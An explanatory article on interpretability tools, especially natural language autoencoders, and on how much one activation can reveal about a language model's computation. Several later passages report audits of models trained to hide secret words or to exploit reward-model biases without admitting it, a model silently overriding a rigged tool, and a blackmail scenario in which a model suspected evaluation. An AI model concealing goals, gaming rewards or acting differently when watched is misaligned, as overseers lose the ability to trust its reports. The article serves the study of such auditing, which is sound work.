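# Can one activation explain a language model's behaviour? The limits of reading a single token at a single layer

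## What does an activation-explanation method read?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To make each prediction from the text it is given, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't understand just by reading them. Interpretability researchers study activations to find out how a model arrives at what it writes. In recent years, several groups have built tools that describe activations in English. A researcher takes one list of numbers from inside the network and feeds it to a second language model, which writes the description.

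Developers already use such descriptions to check models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used one such tool to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions a later use on Claude Opus 4.8, where the descriptions pointed to reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer had mentioned. How far anyone should trust such a finding depends first on how much of the model's computation the tool read.

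### The activation grid

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding, and then applies a series of layers. Every layer works at every token position. Each position keeps a vector of its own, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Write $h_\ell(t)$ for the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, with $h_0(t)$ for the embedding. One layer then computes

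$$a_\ell(t) = \mathrm{Attention}_\ell\big(h_{\ell-1}(1), \dots, h_{\ell-1}(t)\big)$$

$$h_\ell(t) = h_{\ell-1}(t) + a_\ell(t) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(h_{\ell-1}(t) + a_\ell(t)\big)$$

leaving aside some rescaling of the vectors on the way in. The attention part takes the vectors at position $t$ and at all earlier positions, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works only on the vector at position $t$. Attention is therefore the only step that moves information between positions. Without it, a transformer would process every word as if it stood alone.

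Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the stream is a running sum. After layer 24, it equals the embedding plus 24 attention outputs and 24 MLP outputs. A later layer can still cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by its unembedding matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, then picks the next token from those scores. The new token gets its own position, and the process repeats.

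The activation grid arranges these vectors with token positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Each cell holds one activation, which is the residual stream at one position after one layer. The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters that interpretability researchers often use. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore fills 36,000 cells, and a single-activation readout, an explanation produced from one cell, uses about 0.003 per cent of them.

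That percentage makes the loss look worse than it is, because the cells are not independent. The cell at position 800 and layer 24 can hold a lot of information that attention has gathered from the 799 tokens before it. It cannot hold anything from position 801 onwards, because attention draws only on current and earlier positions, and it does not include what layers 25 to 36 add. The share of the relevant information that has reached the chosen cell is therefore the more useful measure, and it cannot be found by counting cells.

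### From scores to sentences

The oldest way to read an activation is with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. The simplest kind takes the dot product of the activation and a learned weight vector, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability with a sigmoid function, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the popularity of probes to a series of studies in the second half of the 2010s that tested whether a layer's activations contained syntactic categories, semantic roles or the length of a sentence. A probe tests only for the property that the researcher chose before training it. If it succeeds, that shows the information is present in the activation, but the model may never use it.

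The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix, which the model normally uses after its last layer, to an activation from an earlier layer. The result is a ranking of vocabulary tokens, roughly the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. A later variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer and applies it to the activation before the unembedding matrix.

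Sparse autoencoders rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on three layers of Qwen3-8B, each with 65,000 entries, about 80 of which were active at a typical token. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training rewards only a good copy of the activation, so a person or another model has to label each entry afterwards by looking at the texts where it is most active.

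All of these tools describe activations using a fixed set of labels, tokens or dictionary entries. A verbalizer, a language model trained to turn activations into text, does not have this limit. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt named one version of this task in *LatentQA* (2024). They fine-tuned a decoder model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using conversations in which an assistant followed a known instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The decoder learned to answer questions such as what tone the assistant takes. Its input included the activations of every token in a chosen part of the conversation, which is a stretch of one row of the grid rather than a single cell.

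Activation oracles are the generalist descendants of that decoder. The input to an oracle consists of a layer number, a string of placeholder tokens, and a question in plain English. If a researcher has collected $K$ activations from layer 18, the prompt names layer 18, has $K$ placeholders, and then poses the question, for instance whether the text is positive in sentiment. At the oracle's own layer 1, the software adds each collected activation $v_i$ to the vector $h_i$ at the matching placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

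$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The scaling lets the same oracle accept vectors of very different sizes and origins. Karvonen and colleagues also gave it differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, a kind of input it was never trained on.

That training drew on about a million examples from three tasks. The largest, with 600,000 examples, was context prediction, which meant taking activations from a passage and producing the tokens that came just before or just after it. Seven classification datasets, recast as yes-or-no questions, supplied another 336,000 examples, and the conversations from LatentQA supplied the remaining 64,000. In each task, the activations came in equal shares from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model. Half of the context-prediction examples used one activation and half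 used a run of neighbouring ones. For classification, the team used single activations in two thirds of the examples, because an oracle given a whole sequence of activations can often do text inversion, which means recovering the input text and then answering from that text.

Both the LatentQA decoder and the activation oracle need someone to ask a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles for comparison and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the scores by up to ten percentage points. The oracles also sometimes gave confident but made-up answers based on a cue in the question. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) receives one activation and produces a free-form description without needing a question.

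| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | usually one activation | a label or a score | the correct label |
| Logit lens | one activation | a ranking of vocabulary tokens | (no training) |
| Sparse autoencoder | one activation | a short list of dictionary entries | a close copy of the activation |
| LatentQA decoder | many positions, one layer | an answer to a question | the known answer |
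| Activation oracle | one or many positions, usually one layer | an answer to a question | the known answer or the neighbouring text |
| NLA | one activation | a description of a few short paragraphs | a close copy of the activation, rebuilt from the text |

These are the standard forms. Wider ones exist, including NLAs that Bazzani and Mossing extended to take in several layers and earlier positions.

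### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In an NLA, the code is English text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two copies of the model they want to study, the target model. One copy becomes the verbalizer and the other the reconstructor.

Suppose a researcher wants to know about position 800 in a transcript. The target model processes the transcript, and the researcher takes the activation at that position from one layer. That layer is about two thirds of the way up in the main Claude experiments, and layer 24 in Bazzani and Mossing's baseline for Qwen3-8B. The verbalizer's prompt, which is always the same, contains a special token and an instruction to describe a vector. The software replaces the token's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer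 then writes its description as it would any other text, without ever receiving the transcript.

The reconstructor receives only the description. It is a copy of the target model cut off after the chosen layer, with a learned linear map plus a constant shift on top. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt, and the map turns the vector at that prompt's last token into an estimate of the original activation.

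Write $V$ for the verbalizer, $R$ for the reconstructor, $h$ for an activation and $z$ for a description. Both models train to reduce the average squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\left[\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is sampled words, and gradients cannot pass back through them. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each receives a higher reward the lower its reconstruction error. Training then makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely. Bazzani and Mossing used eight descriptions for each of 256 activations per step over 500 steps, or about a million descriptions in total. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style.

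A plain copy of the target model has not been trained to take a mid-network activation in place of a word, and it responds with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start on summaries. They cut off texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features of each text that a language model would most need to predict what comes next, with the last feature describing the end of the text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Claude Opus 4.5 never has access to the activations, so its summaries are guesses about which features matter to another model's predictions. Their format, short paragraphs with topic headings, remains after all the later training.

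To measure success the team uses the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation, so the denominator is the error of a system that always guesses the average. If that system had an average squared error of 0.50 and the NLA had one of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. A perfect copy would have an FVE of 1. The FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and it reaches 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

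Given the first line of a couplet in which someone sees a carrot and has to grab it, Opus 4.6 tends to end the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentions a rabbit before the model has written any of the second line. But the descriptions for this prompt also mention an introductory sentence about a short and sweet verse, which does not appear in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed about flat through training. They advise reading for recurring themes rather than single statements.

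### What the objective rewards

The loss function has no term for truth, behaviour or even English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the objective does not require the description to be readable or to have any meaningful relation to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became gibberish while the FVE rose. A description could also score well by quoting the input at length, which would let the reconstructor recompute the activation from the quotation. The finished NLAs do this in part, though the cap on description length limits it.

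Šekrst and Geld turn this into a more general objection. A description can be used to rebuild an activation as long as it distinguishes that activation from others, even if it doesn't correctly say what the activation does. They imagine a description that lists the apologetic words a state responds to, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list of words alone may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the remark about the model's choice, or replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose that maps to nearly the same vector, would hardly change the score.

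The example is hypothetical, but some evidence bears on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims made it worse than deleting false ones did, so the objective does favour truth to a degree. But the effect was noisy, false claims on a related theme mattered more than unrelated ones, and every claim tested was about the input text rather than what the model was doing with it. A result by Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method, fits the objection better. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but that linear probes were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

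Training a method to reconstruct activations can teach it to describe them usefully. On tests where the researchers knew what an activation ought to contain, the descriptions from all three Claude NLAs became more informative as the FVE rose. Bazzani and Mossing saw the same in the first 100 training steps on Qwen3-8B. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but on some tests the descriptions got worse, both at naming a plausible technique behind the model's answer to a mathematics problem and at revealing the period in which a book was written. Squared error is an average over many activations and all their components, so a detail that rarely appears, or that barely moves the vector, can have almost no effect on the score even if it matters a great deal to an auditor.

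A perfect FVE would mean that the text preserves everything in one cell of the grid, but that cell may not contain what produced the model's answer. What the cell contains depends on the target model, and training on reconstruction cannot change it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept a version of this limit. Their NLAs describe what an activation encodes at one point, and cannot show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model carries out. Bazzani and Mossing add that the training may not reward a verbalizer for mentioning useful information from elsewhere in the grid, even when it has access to it, if mentioning it does not help reconstruct the vector being explained.

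## Why can one activation miss part of the computation?

Whether a cell of the activation grid leaves out anything important depends on which behaviour a researcher wants to explain, and on which inputs. Information theory offers an exact way to state this. Let $X$ be the input text, drawn at random from some collection of texts, let $Y$ be the behaviour, and let $h$ be a set of one or more activations. The set is sufficient for the behaviour on those inputs when

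$$I(Y; X \mid h) = 0$$

The left-hand side, the conditional mutual information, is the number of bits that the input still provides about the behaviour to someone who already knows $h$. Since the model computes $h$ from $X$, the total splits into two parts:

$$I(Y; X) = I(Y; h) + I(Y; X \mid h)$$

If the input carries 1 bit of information about whether the model will refuse a request, and one activation carries 0.7 bits of it, the remaining 0.3 bits can only be found elsewhere in the grid.

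The behaviour $Y$ can be the next token, a whole reply or a yes-or-no fact about the reply. Whether an activation is sufficient depends on the collection of inputs as much as on the choice of $Y$. With one fixed prompt, $X$ does not vary, so the shortfall is zero and even an activation irrelevant to the answer counts as sufficient. A cell may also pass the test on prompts that all follow one template but fail it on ordinary text. A claim that one activation explains a behaviour is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the range of inputs.

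### Which activations are sufficient

One cell always passes for the next token. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the model's final step as

$$p(x_{T+1} \mid x_{\le T}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(h_L(T))\big)$$

where $T$ is the last position, $L$ the last layer, $W_U$ the unembedding matrix and LN a rescaling of the vector. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. No other cell appears in the formula, so the last-layer activation at the last position is sufficient for the next token whatever the inputs are. It is the only single cell for which the architecture guarantees this, and it comes so late that describing it does little more than restate the output.

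At lower layers, the guarantee covers a whole row of the grid, meaning the activations at every position. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang et al., 2026) proves that this row, at any layer, determines the next-token distribution. The proof is that each layer applies frozen weights to the vectors below it and takes no other input, so the complete row at layer 18 determines the row at layer 19, and so on to the top. As a check, the team patched residual vectors from one task into another at every layer of six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and found no difference between the patched and original output distributions.

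In general, we can't leave any position out of that row, because an attention head in a higher layer may move its contents to the last position. On a particular prompt, though, most positions may contribute nothing. We have to measure real models to find out how concentrated the relevant information is.

The bottom row consists of the token embeddings, which amount to the prompt itself. The prompt is sufficient for everything the model does with it, but nobody would call it an explanation. A readout needs a sufficient set of activations to avoid leaving something out, but even then it may explain nothing.

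A full row from the middle of the grid is not enough to compute a reply of more than one token. At every layer, attention for a new token uses information from the earlier positions at that same layer. This information is held in two kinds of vector, called keys and values, which the model computes from the residual stream and the software stores to avoid recomputing them. The row at layer 18 is enough to compute the keys and values for layers 19 and above. Those for layers 1 to 18 come from the rows below, so a researcher would also need those rows, or the original tokens to recompute them. Qasim and colleagues call the stored keys and values redundant because a layer's residual vectors determine them exactly. That is true of each layer separately, but it doesn't let a middle row replace the rows below it.

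In Gemma 3-4B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, one activation consists of 2,560 numbers, while the keys and values stored for a single token across all 34 layers consist of 69,632.

A model could in principle store everything needed to predict the later tokens in the last position's vector. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn et al., 2024) calls such a vector a belief state, meaning that some procedure can use it alone to sample the rest of the text with the correct probabilities. The paper proves that perfect next-token prediction does not guarantee a belief state. For example, suppose every text consists of a random digit, a comma and the same digit again. The token after the first digit is always a comma, so the last-layer vector at that digit can encode the comma and nothing else, which isn't enough to predict the second digit. The model can still predict the second digit correctly,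 because at the comma's position an attention head copies the first digit from a lower layer.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to attention in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. A recurrent network has to compress the past into the single state it carries from token to token. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so ordinary training doesn't push it to compress the past in this way, and Teoh and colleagues add a second training objective that does. Large language models may still store plans in one vector, and the rabbit that an NLA found at a line break in Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that they sometimes do, but the theorem removes the reason for assuming it.

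### Why the model attended where it did

The attention step causes a separate difficulty, because its central quantity belongs to two positions at once. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head at position $t$ first gives every position $j$ up to and including $t$ a score:

$$s(t,j) = \frac{\big(W_Q\, h_{\ell-1}(t)\big)^{\top} \big(W_K\, h_{\ell-1}(j)\big)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

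The matrix $W_Q$ turns the activation at $t$ into a query, $W_K$ turns the activation at $j$ into a key, and the score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d$. (The formula leaves out the rescaling of the vectors and the adjustment for word order.) The head then converts the scores into weights and mixes the values accordingly:

$$\alpha(t,j) = \frac{e^{s(t,j)}}{\sum_{k \le t} e^{s(t,k)}} \qquad\quad \mathrm{output}(t) = W_O \sum_{j \le t} \alpha(t,j)\, W_V\, h_{\ell-1}(j)$$

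A head attends to a position when it gives that position a large weight in this mixture. The activation at $t$ determines the query, so a researcher with a good description of that activation might be able to predict what kind of key would score highly. But the score also depends on the key, which the activation at $t$ does not determine. The weight depends on the scores of the other positions as well. With only two positions, one that scores 5 gets 99 per cent of the weight if the other scores 0, but only half if the other also scores 5.

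The activation after the attention step has the same limitation. The vector at $t$ now contains the mixed values, but not the keys or scores. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that a head's query and key matrices determine where it copies from, while its value and output matrices separately determine what it copies. A head can therefore select a position based on one property and copy a different property from it.

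Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to answer multiple-choice questions using information held at another token. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave the model three possible years for the end of the Second World War, with 1945 as option B, and it answered "B". An earlier version of their method, which treated the attention weights as given, traced the output to the "B" in the prompt but didn't explain why the model attended to it. The team then broke the attention scores down into pairs of features, one from the query position and one from the key position. They found that the heads involved favoured positions with a "correct answer" feature, which was present at the right option. A perfect description of the activation at the last position could therefore include "B" but omit the feature at another token that led the model to choose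 it.

The same team studied a sentence that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Here the attention scores depended on a feature at the first "Sally" that marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the team removed this feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

Researchers who want to explain attention therefore work with pairs of positions. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional features that attention heads write to and read from tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the joint space of queries and keys into interpretable components. According to its abstract, the field lacks tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token.

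### A worked example with two bits

A very small model shows both kinds of loss. Its input is three tokens long. The first two, $a$ and $b$, are independent fair coin flips written as 0 or 1, and the third is an equals sign. The model has to output $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. In layer 1, an attention head copies $a$ to the third position. In layer 2, another head copies $b$ there, and the MLP then computes the XOR, adds it to the residual stream and cancels the copies of $a$ and $b$.

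| Activations available | Bits about the output | Bits about $a$ | Bits about $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| last position after layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| last position and $b$'s position after layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| last position after layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| last position after layer 1 and after layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After layer 1, the activation at the last position holds only $a$. Knowing $a$ leaves the two possible outputs equally likely, so this activation carries 0 bits about the output, and the shortfall $I(Y;X \mid h)$ is the full 1 bit. Adding the activation at $b$'s position reduces the shortfall to 0. Neither activation has any information about the output by itself, so searching the grid one cell at a time would find nothing at this layer.

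After layer 2, the last position holds the XOR. That is enough to produce the output, but an XOR of 1 can come from either $a=1, b=0$ or $a=0, b=1$, so the activation carries no information about either bit alone. It also carries no information about the order in which the model fetched the bits, since a model that fetched $b$ in layer 1 and $a$ in layer 2 would end with the same activation. The earlier activation doesn't contain the answer, but reading both activations would reveal both bits, because $a$ and the XOR together determine $b$.

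Whether the activation after layer 1 is sufficient also depends on the set of inputs. If $b$ were 0 in every text, that activation would be sufficient, because the output would always equal $a$.

Unlike in this example, a large model might well keep $a$ and $b$ alongside the XOR, because the residual stream is a running sum. But many layers write to the stream's limited number of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads remove information that earlier layers wrote.

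Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on something close to this example. Their process repeatedly produces two random bits followed by their XOR. An ideal observer has to track where the process is in the cycle and what the bits were, which gives 36 distinct states of belief, many with the same prediction for the next token. Using linear regression, the researchers could not recover these states from the last layer's activations, but they could from the activations of all layers joined into one vector. Distances between the recovered states matched distances between the true ones with an $R^2$ of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. Their explanation is that a distinction that makes no difference to the next token can disappear before the last layer. However,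 linear regression finds only what a weighted sum can extract, so the last layer might still have held the missing distinctions in some other form.

### One activation almost always determines the prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never give the same vector at the last position. A function that never gives the same output for two different inputs is called injective, and its input can in principle be recovered from its output. This result seems to contradict most of what this section has said so far.

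The claim applies to transformers that predict text from left to right and have at least one attention head in each block, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. All their components must be real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, with probability one,

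$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are prompts, $\theta$ stands for the trained weights and $r$ is the final vector at the last token.

The proof takes two prompts and considers the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw lands in with probability zero. Some weights give the two prompts different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore keep the prompts apart with probability one, and training preserves this because gradient descent does not map any region of positive volume into a set of measure zero. Someone could still make prompts collide deliberately by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding, since prompts that differ only in those items would then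 have the same vector.

The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collision at any layer of any model they tested. They also tried every possible next token after each of the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, and again found no collision among more than 343 billion pairs per model. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact collisions at any layer of Llama 3 or Qwen models either, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

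This means that the single activation is sufficient under the formal definition. If $h$ determines the prompt, the prompt adds no information once $h$ is known, so $I(Y;X \mid h) = 0$ for every behaviour $Y$, including tokens the model has yet to write. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information cannot be the reason a probe fails.

The two-bit model is an exception to the theorem only because it gives some positions an attention weight of exactly zero, which a softmax never does. Suppose instead that the head in layer 1 puts 0.999 of its weight on $a$ and 0.001 on $b$. The last position then holds $0.999a + 0.001b$, which is 0, 0.001, 0.999 or 1 for the four possible inputs. These values all differ, so this activation determines both bits and hence the output. Yet layer 2 still reads $b$ from position 2 at full strength, and the 0.001 trace contributes almost nothing to the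 result. Llama-3.1-8B had a similarly small gap at layer 1, where the closest two prompts in the test were 0.001 apart, although the gap had grown to 0.129 by the middle layer.

Recovering a prompt in practice is also much harder than the word "invertible" suggests. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, starts at the first position, tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. But it needs the activations of all positions at one layer. With a vocabulary of 128,255 tokens, as in Llama-3.1-8B, this search takes at most 2.6 million trials for a 20-token prompt. With only the last vector, trying every prompt of that length would take about $10^{102}$ trials, and the team leaves an efficient method for that case to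 future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) reserves the word "invertible" for models whose inverse someone can find, which seems the more useful standard for interpretability.

### Present and usable information

Encrypted messages have the same peculiarity. An intercepted message contains the enemy's plans in full, in the sense that unlimited computation would reveal them, but to anyone without the key it is noise. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from this example and propose a measure that depends on who is reading. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for the best predictor in the family is

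$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[h](Y)\big]$$

and the usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the improvement over guessing without $h$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

The measure equals ordinary mutual information when the family contains every possible function, and it is proportional to $R^2$ when the family contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise. The scores from Shai and colleagues' regressions therefore belong to the same framework.

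Computation can increase usable information, although it cannot increase ordinary mutual information. In the two-bit model, a linear probe that reads the activations at both positions after layer 1 receives both $a$ and $b$. But it can output only $\sigma(w_1 a + w_2 b + c)$, and no choice of weights does better on XOR than answering one half every time. The activations contain 1 bit of information about the XOR, and the probe can use 0 bits of it. After the MLP in layer 2 computes the XOR, the same kind of probe can use the whole bit, even though no new information about the input has entered. A researcher who asks how the model reached its answer wants to know about this step of computation.

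Combining this measure with the definition of sufficiency gives a stricter test. An activation $h$ is sufficient for a family of readers $\mathcal{V}$ if the best reader in the family predicts the behaviour from $h$ as well as any predictor could from the full input, that is, if $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = H(Y \mid X)$. Injectivity guarantees this equality when $\mathcal{V}$ contains all functions, but not when the readers are linear probes or a verbalizer. An NLA's training objective also does little to reward preserving the small differences that distinguish prompts.

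How much we find in a cell thus depends partly on the method. Lombardo and colleagues compared the logit lens with a tuned lens in two models with 32 billion parameters and vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens. At layer 1, the tuned lens ranked the model's eventual next token first in about 20 per cent of cases, while the logit lens found almost nothing until the last phase of the computation. Lombardo and colleagues take this as evidence that the prediction is present early in a hidden form. But Elhage and colleagues showed that a model with no layers can learn which word tends to follow which from the current token's embedding alone. A tuned lens at layer 1 could learn the same statistics from its training data and make some correct guesses that depend little on the model's own computation.

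A more powerful verbalizer makes this problem worse. If it can recover both bits from an early activation, it can also compute their XOR and output the answer before the target model has computed it. In the extreme case, the verbalizer reconstructs the input text from the activation (text inversion), and the explanation contains the verbalizer's reasoning instead of the target model's.

The model's later layers also read the activation, using weights fixed by training. An attention head reads a small subspace of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and anything outside that subspace has no effect on the head. In the two-bit model, a sufficiently precise instrument could detect the trace of $b$, but erasing it would hardly change the output. To test whether the later layers use what a description mentions, researchers alter the activation and observe the output.

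If someone found a fast way to invert a single activation, it would recover only the prompt. To learn how the model got from the prompt to its answer, they would still have to run the model on that prompt and examine the activations in between.

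## Is the relevant information at one token position or spread over many?

A researcher who reads a single activation has to pick a token position before knowing where the relevant information is. For some behaviours, any position in a long stretch of text would work, but for others, moving one token along gives a description with no trace of the answer.

An early study made single positions look promising. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues tested how much one hidden state in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, reveals about the tokens beyond the next one. They trained linear maps to predict later states from it, and also transplanted it into a different prompt and let the model continue. At some layers, the model's subsequent tokens could be predicted from a single state with more than 48 per cent accuracy. Set phrases probably account for part of this,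 since "York" is often a good guess once a state predicts "New". GPT-J often kept information about later tokens in one vector, although next-token training does not require it to. However, the score is an average over ordinary text, and an auditor usually wants to find one particular fact, such as a hidden motive, which the model may keep at only a few positions.

### Information at a single position

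Researchers can check where a model stores a fact if they planted the fact themselves. They do this with model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden property. A taboo model, for example, is trained to conceal a secret word. Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLAs on 20 taboo models based on Qwen3-8B, with 100 prompts for each. The NLA wrote one description of the token that opens the assistant's turn, and a judge model used it to make three guesses at the secret word. The test counted a success if any guess was right. The choice of token matters a great deal, because the descriptions mention the secret far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else.

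Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a more elaborate secret at the same place. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to please reward models, the models that score answers during training. Its training documents described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them without admitting it. The auditor was an AI agent that could question the model and apply an NLA to its responses. In a typical successful run, the agent prompted one of the odd behaviours and then found NLA descriptions of it as a known reward-model bias. These descriptions appeared most often at the Assistant token, the part of the conversation template that marks the start of the model's turn.

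In a separate test with nine prompts, descriptions of the Assistant token sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was a general question about hidden goals. The test covered only that token, where earlier work had already found related features, so it doesn't show what other tokens contain. The audits are better evidence, since the agent read other parts of the responses too. A plausible explanation for both secrets is that at the start of its turn the model has read the whole request and written none of the reply, so anything that should affect the entire reply is useful there.

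The best position is a different one if the researcher also has the model from before the secret training. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt $x$ and subtracted their activations at each position $p$:

$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p(x;\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}) - h_p(x;\theta_{\mathrm{orig}})$$

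An NLA's descriptions of these differences revealed the secret word for most of the taboo models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, in the fixed opening of the conversation. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the activations there are the same whatever the user asks.

Both findings can be right. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes what the two models share, and at the opening positions this may leave little besides the effect of the fine-tuning. In the raw activation, the same effect could be too small to show up in a description. If so, where a researcher finds the secret depends on whether they read one model's activation or the difference between the two models' activations.

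Another experiment by Blasi Núñez and colleagues shows how abruptly descriptions can change from one token to the next. It uses word arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen". The team ran 905 words through a short prompt, one at a time, and took activations at the word itself and at the template tokens after it. They then combined the activations of three words, always from the same position, and checked whether the NLA's description included the expected fourth word. At the words' own position, 80 to 87 per cent of descriptions included it across four models. At the marker that opens the next turn, the figure for Qwen2.5-7B was 54 per cent. At the role name that follows, the descriptions for all four models mentioned none of the words. At the template's final newline, 87 per cent of descriptions for Llama-3.3-70B included the expected word again, but the signal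 did not recover for the three smaller models.

The Llama result means the information didn't simply fade with distance. The newline can attend directly to the word, so the model can carry information there without leaving anything readable at the role name. These vectors were sums of three activations, and the NLAs weren't trained on such sums, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary readings. But an uninformative description at one position is poor evidence about the next position.

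In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA descriptions mentioned deception and something incorrect at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at the tokens before it. The team concluded that the model was noticing the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. This reading is reasonable, but it assumes that the descriptions of the earlier tokens were complete, and another test in the same paper gives a reason to doubt that. In a scenario that offered the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that the scenario might be an evaluation, but descriptions of the tokens right next to those words did not mention this suspicion.

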